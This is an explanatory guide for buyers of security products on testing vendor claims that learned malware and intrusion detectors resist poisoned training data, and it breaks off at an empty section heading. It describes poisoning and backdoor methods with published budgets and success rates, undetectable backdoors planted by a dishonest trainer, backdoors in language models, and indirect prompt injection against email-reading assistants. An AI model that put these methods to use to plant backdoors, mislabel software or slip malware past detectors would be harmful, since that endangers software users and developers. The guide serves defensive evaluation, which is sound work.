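# Can a vendor show that an AI security product resists crafted training inputs? The evidence and the questions to ask

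## How security detectors learn, and where an attacker's input can enter

Security software has long recognised malware by signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts take from known malicious files and scanners look for in new ones. Many products now also use learned detectors, or rely on them entirely. To build one, the vendor gathers a large collection of files, emails or network records, marks each item malicious or harmless, and runs a training program that searches for a rule that reproduces those marks. No programmer writes the rule, and often nobody can fully explain it. *AI for Security* (Rhode, 2023), a guide for people who build or buy such products, lists malware scanning, phishing filters, intrusion detection and the monitoring of user behaviour among the established uses. Learned detectors are attractive because they can be adapted quickly. Attackers change their methods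 so often that hand-written rules need constant updating, while a model can pick up new patterns from new data.

Attackers, however, write part of that new data, including malware and phishing emails. If a vendor refused everything an attacker might have touched, its detector would have no malicious examples to learn from. An attacker can therefore try to make a detector give the verdict the attacker wants on inputs the attacker chooses. How that might work depends on which steps of the vendor's process accept outside input, and from whom.

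### One file's way through the pipeline

Suppose an accountant receives ledger.exe, the installer for a small bookkeeping program, and uploads it to VirusTotal to check whether it is safe. VirusTotal is a public service that runs a file past many antivirus engines and returns their verdicts. It says its original idea was an exchange in which anyone could send a suspicious file and antivirus companies got new malware samples in return. Under VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service*, the service immediately sent each sample to its partners, who used the results to improve their systems. Premium customers may also receive submitted files, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. The accountant has unintentionally put ledger.exe within reach of companies that train detectors, and an attacker can deliberately do the same with any file.

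Besides public uploads, vendors collect files and activity records, known as telemetry, from products running on customers' machines. Rhode notes that vendors may depend on customer data to keep their models relevant. An attacker can add to this telemetry by emailing a customer, infecting one, or buying a licence. Vendors also take in threat feeds, which are lists of samples and verdicts shared by other firms, along with anything malicious those firms missed. The volume of samples rules out much human checking. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day.

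Next, ledger.exe needs a label. Security analysts can supply one, slowly and at some expense, or the vendor can run the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does. Very often, though, the label comes from a set of antivirus engines. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how these engines' verdicts spread into research datasets. EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, takes its labels from VirusTotal results. SOREL-20M combines several security sources with vendors' detections, and the Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge relies on a single vendor. Detectors that researchers train on these collections inherit the errors in their labels.

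Antivirus engines also change their verdicts on the same file over time, according to research cited by Rhode, which found that labels were more stable when a minimum number of engines had to agree. If a vendor sets that minimum at five and only three engines flag ledger.exe as malicious, the file enters the training data as harmless. Anyone can upload a file, read the verdicts, change the file and upload it again, so outsiders can influence labels without assigning them.

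Before training, software has to turn the file into numbers, called features. Dolejš and colleagues use features that describe how often each byte value occurs, which text strings and libraries the file contains, and how the file is laid out. Whoever wrote the file largely controls these numbers, provided the program still works. A subtler weakness arises when the labels come from antivirus engines. An engine may base its verdict on one short byte pattern, whereas the features summarise much more of the file. Yang and colleagues point out that a small edit can therefore reverse the engine's verdict while barely changing the features. The training data may then contain two files with almost identical features but opposite labels.

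The step at which new samples and labels enter the training data is ingestion, and Dolejš and colleagues write it down in one line. In slightly simplified notation, let D be the vendor's existing training data, F the incoming feed and P the attacker's files. Let Γ be the procedure that labels a new file 1 for malicious or 0 for harmless, or rejects it. The updated training data are:

D′ = D ∪ { (x, Γ(x)) : x ∈ F ∪ P and Γ(x) ≠ reject }

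The training set contains every file that receives a label, together with that label. The formula treats F and P alike because nothing marks the attacker's files as different, and Γ is the only filter.

Vendors of products built on language models commonly start with another company's base model and adapt it through further training, called fine-tuning. The base model's supplier can therefore influence the product, and so can anyone who planted text in the supplier's training data, much of which comes from the public web. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers can offer maliciously designed base models, and note that researchers have found hidden malicious behaviour that persists through later fine-tuning. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) reference taxonomy of attacks on learning systems.

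Next, the vendor validates the new model by running it on files kept out of training and counting the errors. If no attacker has touched those files, the result is clean-set accuracy. But a test set drawn from the same feed and labeled by the same engines as the training data may also contain the attacker's files, in which case the model is scored as correct when it reproduces a wrong label. After validation, the vendor sends the new model to customers as a routine update. Outsiders should not be able to influence the model at that point unless they break into the vendor's build or update servers.

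Customers then send feedback on the detector's decisions. A mail user presses "report as safe", or an analyst closes an alarm about ledger.exe as mistaken. If the vendor uses this feedback in the next round of training, each response becomes a label from someone the vendor probably doesn't know, and an attacker with a few hundred mail accounts can submit a few hundred false labels. How soon those labels affect the model depends on the retraining schedule. Rhode distinguishes between models that stay frozen after training, those the vendor retrains periodically, and those that learn continuously. A frozen model can't be poisoned further, but its accuracy falls as malware changes, so freezing is a poor long-term solution for a malware scanner.

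### Names for the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls, and knows. The goals against a detector are to make it unusable (an availability breakdown), to make it give the output the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or to extract confidential information (a privacy compromise). Steering is an integrity violation. Attackers range from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system and use its ordinary interfaces, to white-box attackers, who know the training data and the model in full.

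In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes a detector's behavior by tampering with its training data. For example, an attacker gets several hundred variants of a ransomware program into the vendor's feed with harmless labels, and the next version of the detector lets the original ransomware pass. NIST calls this targeted poisoning, because the damage is confined to a few chosen files. In availability poisoning, the attacker makes the detector less accurate overall. In an early case from 2008, researchers stuffed spam with words common in legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would start blocking legitimate messages. The difference matters to a buyer because availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, while targeted poisoning may not. A single wrong verdict in a test set of a million files changes the accuracy by one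 ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that works through a trigger. For example, an attacker might plant many harmless programs in the training data, all with the same odd phrase in their description field. The detector learns to associate the phrase with harmless programs, and the attacker can later add it to any malware to get it past the detector. The attacker must be able to influence the training data and later modify the malicious file, but doesn't have to decide in advance which malware to protect.

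In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained detector misses it, without interfering with the training. The alterations can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images to confuse it. A product can be strong against poisoning and weak against evasion, or the reverse, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

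In a targeted false alarm, the attacker wants a harmless file or sender blocked. A competitor of the firm behind ledger.exe might submit doctored copies of the program that antivirus engines label malicious, so that the detector flags the genuine installer after retraining. Yang and colleagues call this defamation. It harms the software's developer and users, who may have no contract with the detector's vendor and no way to find out what went wrong.

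In clean-label poisoning, a NIST category, the attacker controls the planted examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give malware classification as a natural case, because the platform's antivirus engines do the labelling. The attacker has no direct control over those labels, but Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the labels that come back and choose what to submit accordingly. This is much closer to control than the category suggests. A vendor who says that outsiders cannot set its labels has not ruled out this indirect influence.

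Buyers may also see the phrase "crafted-input pattern training". It is not in NIST's glossary, but it describes poisoning, in which someone plants specially made inputs so that the detector learns a pattern from them. The phrase does not make clear that the training is the vendor's own. A close match in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of security techniques, is *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*. That entry defines data poisoning as introducing crafted examples or labels that leave false associations in the model, so that attacker behaviour passes as normal or harmless patterns raise alarms.

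### Where the learning happens

The ledger.exe pipeline belongs to a centrally trained product. The vendor builds one model and ships it to every customer, so a single successful poisoning reaches them all. Central training also lets one team inspect the data and one outside tester examine the model on behalf of all buyers.

Other products learn on the customer's own network. They record traffic or user behaviour for a time, treat that record as normal, and raise an alarm when activity departs from it. Labels play little part in this training. If an intruder is already active during the recording, the product learns the intruder's behaviour as normal, and Rhode warns that a baseline free of abnormal activity is hard to obtain in a live environment. Later updates can bring in an attacker's input too. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors for industrial control systems that operators often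 retrain on operating data because the plant's readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining can make the real attack look ordinary later. Because each customer ends up with a different model, the vendor's tests on its own network cannot show that any customer's model is resistant.

Attackers can also influence assistants built on language models without touching their training. Such a product might read a suspicious email and summarise it for an analyst. If the email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to report the message as harmless, the assistant may comply. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues attribute it to the model receiving its instructions and the material it examines through the same channel. Some assistants also draw on a store of reference documents, where a planted document can keep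 influencing answers for as long as it stays there. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that no customer data enters its training, even though outsiders can still influence what the product reports.

Many products combine these designs, for instance a centrally trained malware model, a local traffic baseline and an assistant that explains the alarms. Evidence about one component does not apply to the others.

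### From a promise to a testable claim

"Our product resists poisoning" is not yet a claim that anyone can test. It leaves open whether the attacker uploads public files or works in the vendor's labelling team, whether ten planted files were tried or ten million, and what would count as a failure. Almost any result is compatible with it. A testable version fixes four things:

*An attacker with access route R, able to insert at most k samples, succeeds on a chosen target with probability at most p, while clean-set accuracy stays above a stated level.*

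The values below are invented and describe no real product.

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Route R | The attacker can upload files to public scanning services and read the verdicts, and has no other access |
| Budget k | At most 500 of the attacker's files enter a training set of five million (0.01%) |
| Success rate p | After retraining, at most 2% of the targets the attacker picked in advance get the verdict the attacker wanted |
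| Clean-set accuracy | On a named test set, the detector catches at least 97% of malware and flags at most 0.1% of harmless files |

A claim in this form can fail a test. Suppose a tester picks 200 targets, attacks each one within the stated route and budget, and succeeds on ten. If the true success rate were 2% and the attempts were independent, ten or more successes would occur in fewer than one test in a hundred, so the tester would have good grounds for rejecting the claim.

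The route should include what the attacker knows, since an outsider guessing at the features is a weaker opponent than a former employee. The budget has to be finite, because any learned detector will fail if the attacker supplies the whole training set. The vendor should give a success rate so that one failed attack can't be presented as resistance. Clean-set accuracy is also needed, because a detector that flags every file never lets the attacker's malware through but is useless. The vendor should name the test set behind the accuracy figure. Dolejš and colleagues, for example, aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.5% in their baseline detector but measured 3.2% on held-out files, before any poisoning.

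The form also applies to the other designs, with some changes. For a product that learns a local baseline, k might be the number of hours of attacker activity during the learning period. For a language-model assistant, it might be the number of messages or documents the attacker can get the model to read, and the retraining step is omitted.

Published attacks fit the same four slots, so they can be compared with a vendor's figures. In the laboratory setting of Yang and colleagues, the route was ordinary submission to labelling services, and the budget was 0.06% of the training data per target. The attack succeeded on 92.08% of targets on average, while F1, a score that combines missed malware with false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. In a training set of five million files, 0.06% would be 3,000 files, six times the invented budget in the table. That experiment would give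 a buyer good reason to ask why the vendor stopped at 500, though it would not refute the invented claim. Such comparisons are often impossible, however. Vassilev and colleagues complain that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that papers' results routinely can't be compared because their assumptions and methods differ.

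## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

A robustness certificate is a proof that a verdict cannot change if the attacker alters no more than a stated amount of data or input, called the budget. It covers every attack within that budget, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that someone tried. A certificate is the strongest evidence a vendor could offer of resistance to poisoning. However, the known methods greatly reduce accuracy at the budgets that matter for a malware feed, and they assume that whoever trains the model is honest.

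### One planted file changes one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a method that works with any kind of learned detector. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a file into a number, assigns each training file to one of k parts. The number depends only on the file and its label, so adding other files cannot move it to a different part. The vendor then trains k separate models, one on each part. All k models vote on each new file, and the most common verdict wins.

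Suppose a competitor of the firm behind ledger.exe gets one doctored copy of the program, labeled malicious, into the feed. The hash sends that copy to a single part, say part 17. The other models train on the same files as they would have without it, so they are unchanged and vote the same way. Only model 17 can change its vote on the genuine ledger.exe.

Let a be the number of votes for the winning verdict and b the number for the other one. At worst, a planted file turns one vote for the winner into a vote for the loser, which shrinks the margin a − b by two. After r planted files the margin is still at least a − b − 2r. The verdict therefore survives any number of planted files up to

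r* = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the losing verdict and 0 if it would not. If 160 of 200 models call ledger.exe harmless and ties count as harmless, the margin is 120 and the verdict survives 60 planted files. Deleting a training file costs the attacker the same as inserting one. Altering a file, or flipping its label, counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another that may land in a different part.

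The guarantee extends to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger would not have worked on a detector trained without the planted files. If the trigger fools that detector too, the attack is evasion and the guarantee does not apply.

A vendor can compute r* from the training data it has, including any files an attacker has already planted. If there are at most r* planted files, deleting them all would not change the verdict, so the verdict is the one that clean data would have produced. It may still be wrong, since clean data produce errors too. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many files were planted. The vendor has to assume a number, and the guarantee may not hold if the real number is higher.

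The proof also depends on keeping the parts separate. If the vendor computes any setting from the whole training set, one planted file can affect every model at once. Levine and Feizi found and corrected this problem in a training program they reused, which scaled images with constants taken from all the data even when it trained on a subset. Training must also be repeatable, with files in a sorted order and fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged part always yields an unchanged model. If a vendor fine-tunes all k models from the same purchased base model, the certificate covers only files planted in the vendor's feed, not those planted in the base model's data.

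### What a useful budget costs

Yang and colleagues' experiments give a realistic size for the division. They trained detectors on about 168,700 files, 70% of a collection of 241,070 Windows programs, and planted up to 100 files for each of 60 targets, or up to 6,000 in all. All the planted files count against the certificate for any single target, because a file planted for one target can also change a vote on another.

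| Planted files to tolerate | Parts needed if the vote is unanimous | Training files per part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 33,700 |
| 100 | about 200 | 840 |
| 6,000 | about 12,000 | 14 |

Splitting the training data into five parts leaves each model plenty to learn from, but the certificate covers at most two crafted files. The theorem is therefore consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that a five-part ensemble lowered average attack success only from 92.08% to 86.38%. With 12,000 parts, each model would learn from about seven malicious and seven harmless programs, and all 12,000 models would have to agree.

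Collecting more data does not allow larger parts if the attacker's share stays the same. When planted files make up a fraction f of the training set, each part can hold only about 1/(2f) files. At a share of 0.06%, each part holds about 830 files. At 0.01%, the hypothetical budget of 500 files in five million, each of 1,000 parts holds 5,000 files. A model might learn something useful from 5,000 files, but weaker models also disagree more often. If only 800 of the 1,000 models agree, the certificate covers about 300 planted files, compared with 500 when they all agree. The product would also have to run 1,000 models on every file it scans.

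Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on images. They report certified accuracy, the share of test samples that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget. The last column below gives the budget, in inserted or deleted training images, at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Task | Parts | Images per part | Ordinary accuracy | Budget at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
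| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | not reached |

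The method does well on digits because a model can learn them from a few dozen images. On the other two tasks, adding parts lowered both the accuracy and the certificate. Malware is probably more like those harder tasks, since a part with a few hundred files will contain no examples of many malware families. These experiments did not test malware, however.

Levine and Feizi also describe a variant that defends against an attacker who can change labels but not samples. It divides only the labels into parts, and every model learns general features from the whole unlabelled collection. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this variant kept 89.02% ordinary accuracy, and its certified accuracy stayed at 50% or more with up to 392 false labels. A vendor might use it against false feedback on mail collected from trusted sources. It does not suit a public malware feed, because there the attacker supplies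 the files.

Later research has improved the certificates without removing their drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each sample in several models according to a fixed plan, which gives larger certificates. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) instead randomises the whole process, training on random subsets with added noise so that a few corrupted samples have little influence on the result. But there may be a limit to how far any method can reduce the drawback. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A better voting method could not then avoid the arithmetic above, though a detector that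 learns from fewer examples would ease it.

### Certificates for altered inputs

A vendor that advertises "certified robustness" may mean a certificate against evasion, not against crafted training inputs. Such certificates usually rest on randomised smoothing, in which the detector classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common result. If nearly all the copies get the same result, slightly altering the input cannot change the majority result, because the noisy copies of the altered input look much like those of the original.

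With noise drawn from a normal distribution, the verdict holds for any change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise, p is a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the winning verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is a distance across all the noisy features taken together.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied this to language models that classify records of network connections, adding noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 such features. Each verdict used 200 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. If all 200 copies agree, p is about 0.966, and with σ at 0.25 the radius is about 0.46, on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1. That covers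 an attacker who shifts all 14 features by 5% of their range, a change of length 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19.

At that 5% budget, certified accuracy was between 55% and 100% on CIC-IDS-2018 and a second dataset, HIKARI-2021. Models trained without noisy examples mostly reached only 14% to 33%. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, the standard training recipe gave at most 24%, and Li had to increase the number of noisy training copies to reach 76% with one model and 69% with another. A vendor's certificate from one network is therefore weak evidence about another network.

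The certificate also doesn't cover some changes an attacker could make. TCP flags are on-or-off markers in a packet, and flipping one moves that feature across its entire range, far outside the radius. Moving a connection from port 443 to port 50,000 shifts the port feature by about three quarters of its range. An attacker can make either change at will, as long as the attack still works afterwards. Li also leaves out features that an attacker can influence only through sustained behaviour, such as the average timing of a whole exchange.

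This kind of certificate suits malware files even less well. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that a change to a photograph must be small to go unnoticed, whereas nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program. An attacker can add megabytes of padding as long as the program still runs. The paper also cites earlier work in which smoothing a Windows malware detector substantially lowered its accuracy.

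Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues report no such loss in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026). Their smoothed detector reached 99.81% ordinary accuracy, against 99.75% for the same kind of model without smoothing. With random noise in 40% of the feature groups, it still scored 99.32%, while the unsmoothed model fell to 90.28%. The 99.32% is not certified accuracy, because random noise is much milder than a change that an attacker has chosen. The formula above, which they use for their certificate, also does not justify the radius they state. It requires normally distributed noise on every feature the guarantee covers, but their procedure sets some groups of features to zero and adds noise to only a tenth of the features in the remaining groups.

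Some malware detectors apply the same voting idea to raw bytes. They delete or mask random bytes before each vote, or base each vote on a single window of the file, so that an inserted block can influence only some of the votes. These certificates are suited to attacks that overwrite or append a limited stretch of bytes. *EXE-Bench* (2026) ranks 30 Windows malware detectors, including several of this type, by their usability in practice.

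Gimenez and colleagues replace the size limit with a list of the transformations available to the attacker. They choose features that those transformations can only increase, such as the number of sections in a program or of functions it imports, and train a detector whose malice score never falls when a feature rises. A file that scored as malicious therefore still does, whatever the attacker adds. Their feature set has only 40 entries, while common sets have thousands, and many ordinary features don't qualify. For example, the share of a given byte value falls when the attacker pads the file with other bytes.

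The guarantee holds only against an attacker limited to the listed transformations. Gimenez and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code, which fits a criminal who rents a finished tool but not the programmer who wrote it. The guarantee prevents malware from passing as harmless, but it doesn't prevent false alarms. Someone who wants to cause one can add suspicious content to a harmless program to raise its score.

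None of these certificates covers poisoning, because they all take the trained model as given. If planted training files have caused a detector to classify a certain ransomware program as safe, it may classify the noisy copies of that program as safe too, and the certificate will then confirm the wrong verdict.

### Backdoors that no efficient test will find

The discussion so far has assumed that whoever trains the model follows the prescribed procedure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. The trainer can use the key to alter any input slightly and get whatever verdict they choose. To anyone without the key, the classifier appears honestly trained. For a security product, the dishonest trainer might be the supplier of a base model, a contractor,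 an employee or the vendor.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such backdoors exist and no efficient test will find them. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their two results differ in what the tester may examine and in which models they cover.

In the query-only result, the tester can submit inputs and read the verdicts but cannot look inside the model. The result covers every kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The trainer adds a routine that treats one portion of each input as a message and another as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When the signature is valid, the routine overrides the verdict.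 A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs does not help in making a new one. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the routine, since the construction does not hide it, but could not set it off without the secret key.

The result for testers with access to the weights is stronger but much narrower. Even with the full model, the training data and the random numbers used in training, the tester cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of small network with a single hidden layer, both starting from randomly chosen features. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same problems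 for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find (the sparse principal component analysis problem). In both cases the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor can be reused by anyone who captures one backdoored input along with its original, because the key is a fixed pattern added to the input.

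Commercial detectors are seldom networks of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it would survive the further training that most networks undergo. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that an inspector with full access to a deep network or a set of decision trees could find a backdoor. Most buyers, though, can only submit files to a product and read the output. The query-only result applies to them whatever model the product uses, so no trial they run, however large, can rule out a backdoor planted by the trainer.

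The result about weights also limits what an inspector can conclude about robustness. Suppose a training method always produces detectors that are immune to small alterations of their inputs. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting detector looks just as robust, but every input has a slightly altered version that it misjudges. The inspector would therefore need evidence about how the model was made. A trainer could offer a cryptographic proof of the algorithm and data used, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

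### A malicious trainer and an outsider

Someone who uploads files to a public scanning service cannot add a routine to the model or choose its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) shows what this implies for attacks that use a secret rule to decide which inputs count as triggers. In these attacks, the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

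A backdoor installed through training examples cannot both work and be impossible to reconstruct. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the model has learned the secret rule that determines which inputs trigger it. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as trigger or non-trigger, can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the vendor's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor is not installed.

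Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This gives a vendor only limited reassurance. The defender needs access to the model's weights and a supply of labelled triggers, which in practice come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigating an incident. The theorem concerns reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, which Kaneko separates from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also requires the poisoned examples to come from the same mix of inputs on which the backdoor later operates, and it excludes files that the attacker has specially optimised around the secret rule.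 A real attacker need not respect these conditions. The difference between the two attackers is still useful to a buyer, because a careful vendor can hope to investigate and repair damage done by an outsider, but may be unable to do so when the trainer is dishonest.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, the remaining option is to treat every model as suspect and apply a repair that would disable any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can prepare a model to withstand an obvious repair, further training on trusted data. The trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which networks normally learn. A client who ran a few more rounds of training would therefore leave the backdoor in place.

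Smoothing, which averages a suspect model's answers over random noise added to each input, works better. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged model gives nearly the same answer for any two inputs much closer together than the noise level. A backdoor that relies on a small alteration therefore stops working, even if nobody has located it or knows it exists. The method needs only a constant number of queries per input and does not require trusting the model. It is accurate only if similar inputs usually deserve similar verdicts, and its errors increase with the amount of noise.

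The user also has to know roughly how large the trainer's alteration will be. A trainer who learns the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop it may make the detector useless on ordinary inputs. Later theoretical work has addressed both defences and attacks. The 2025 Symposium on Theory of Computing included a paper on removing backdoors, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models: Backdoor Removal without Detection*. According to Kaneko's summary, Christiano and colleagues (2025) obtained backdoors that no defence can stop when the attacker chooses the model's function directly.

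For a malware scanner, the limit on trigger size is the hardest condition to meet. An attacker can make a trigger in a program as long as they like, so a vendor has no natural noise level to choose. Certificates that cover only small changes fit malware badly for the same reason.

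## Controlled experiments that poison detectors

Certificates cover only small budgets, so most of what is known about poisoned detectors comes from experiments. Researchers typically train a detector on a large collection of files, pick some targets, add crafted files to the training data, train again, and count how many targets now get the wrong verdict. A successful attack is strong evidence against a claim of resistance that covers the same route, budget and kind of detector. A failed attack is weaker evidence for such a claim, because a better attack might have worked.

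### Backdoors that need no false labels

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that training data can be poisoned even when it is accurately labelled. They planted a backdoor using only harmless, correctly labelled programs, with a particular combination of file properties as the trigger.

The main experiment used 600,000 training files from EMBER, a collection of Windows programs. The attacker planted 6,000 programs, equal to 1% of that number. In the worst case for the defender, the attacker could choose any eight of the 2,351 features and set their values freely. A decision-tree detector then recognised fewer than 3% of the malware files it had caught before the trigger was added to them.

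Real programs are harder to change than lists of numbers. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that they could alter independently in a Windows program. When the attack used only those features, the same detector still caught 56% to 83% of the triggered malware, depending on how the attacker chose the trigger. In sandbox runs, only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered files kept their malicious behaviour. The attack also worked on other file types. A PDF detector caught only 21% of triggered malware when 1.5% of its training data was poisoned, and an Android detector caught 43% when 2% was poisoned.

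Most criminals don't need a backdoor that protects any malware. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits shared by one malware family. (Limin Yang, the first author, is not the Jieshuai Yang who led *Weaponizing Ground Truth*.) Using 149,534 Android apps, they planted the trigger in about 100 harmless apps, or 0.1% of the training set. Across ten malware families, between 74% and 98% of the triggered malware passed as harmless. F1 on untouched apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean detector.

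Those results came from editing the feature lists directly. When the researchers built the trigger into app code for three of the families, 79% to 93% of the malware still evaded detection. In a separate test on the same three families, the training data included about two thirds of each family's untriggered samples, correctly labeled. This helped the defender only a little, and the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

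Researchers had demonstrated similar attacks on network defences well before this. Severi and colleagues trace the idea to work on systems that automatically wrote signatures for computer worms. An attacker could plant misleading patterns in the traffic so that such a system would rely on features the real worm would later leave out.

### False labels from antivirus engines

Later work showed that an outsider can control the verdicts of several independent antivirus engines, which Severi and colleagues had assumed was not possible. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added a small, well-known malicious file to harmless Android apps, in a place that three common feature extractors ignore. The apps behaved as before and their extracted features did not change, but on average 20 engines labelled them malicious.

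In a collection of about 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the detectors' performance by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. An attacker could get a chosen harmless app flagged by poisoning only 0.015% of the training data, and in some configurations five doctored copies of the app were enough. However, the attack depends on a known blind spot, and Yang and colleagues point out that the blind spot disappears if the detector reads the part of the app where the attacker hid the file.

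Yang and colleagues' own 2026 experiment does not depend on such a blind spot and works on both malicious and harmless files. They chose 60 targets, 30 of each kind. For each target, they altered a copy slightly so that antivirus engines gave it the opposite label, then made further copies with one small change each. The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 engines together, in which case a file counted as harmless only if every engine passed it.

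The engines were easy to mislead individually. Attempts to get malware labelled harmless succeeded 91% of the time on average across the 13 engines, and 83% of the time against Defender, the most resistant. These attempts changed fewer than one byte in ten thousand. Attempts to get harmless programs labelled malicious worked on ten of the engines, with an average success rate of 86% among those ten.

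Yang and colleagues then retrained eight detectors from scratch with the planted files included. The detectors variously examine summary statistics, raw bytes, file structure, program instructions, a graph of the program, or an image made from its bytes. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew nothing about any of the detectors. They tested the detectors on the original, unaltered target files.

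| Planted files per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets together | Attack success, Defender labels | Attack success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The last entry is the study's headline figure of 92.08%. The poison for each target made up about 0.06% of the training data, but the detectors were trained on the poison for all 60 targets at once, which made up 3.7%. An attacker with a single target would plant far less. Yang and colleagues tested that case with the WannaCry ransomware and with the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 13-engine labels and five planted files, four of the eight detectors passed WannaCry as benign and six flagged Kaspersky's program as malicious. With 100 planted files,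 all eight got both wrong.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the attack. The clean detectors had an average F1 of 97.43%, and that average fell by at most 0.15 percentage points in any poisoned setting. The largest loss for any single detector was 0.54 points. A vendor could easily attribute a change of that size to normal variation between training runs.

The attack worked less consistently on VirusTotal. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware files, along with the originals. For the harmless programs, the average number of engines reporting malware rose from 0 to 25.9. People who build training sets often treat about ten detections as enough for a malicious label, so this half of the attack works against a real labelling service. For the malware, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for a harmless label.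 Yang and colleagues think that extending the alterations to more engines might lower the number enough, but they have not shown this.

For a vendor that takes its labels from VirusTotal, the evidence for targeted false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence for missed malware. A vendor that relies on one engine or a few has reason to worry about both.

### Lost recall with almost no loss in ranking

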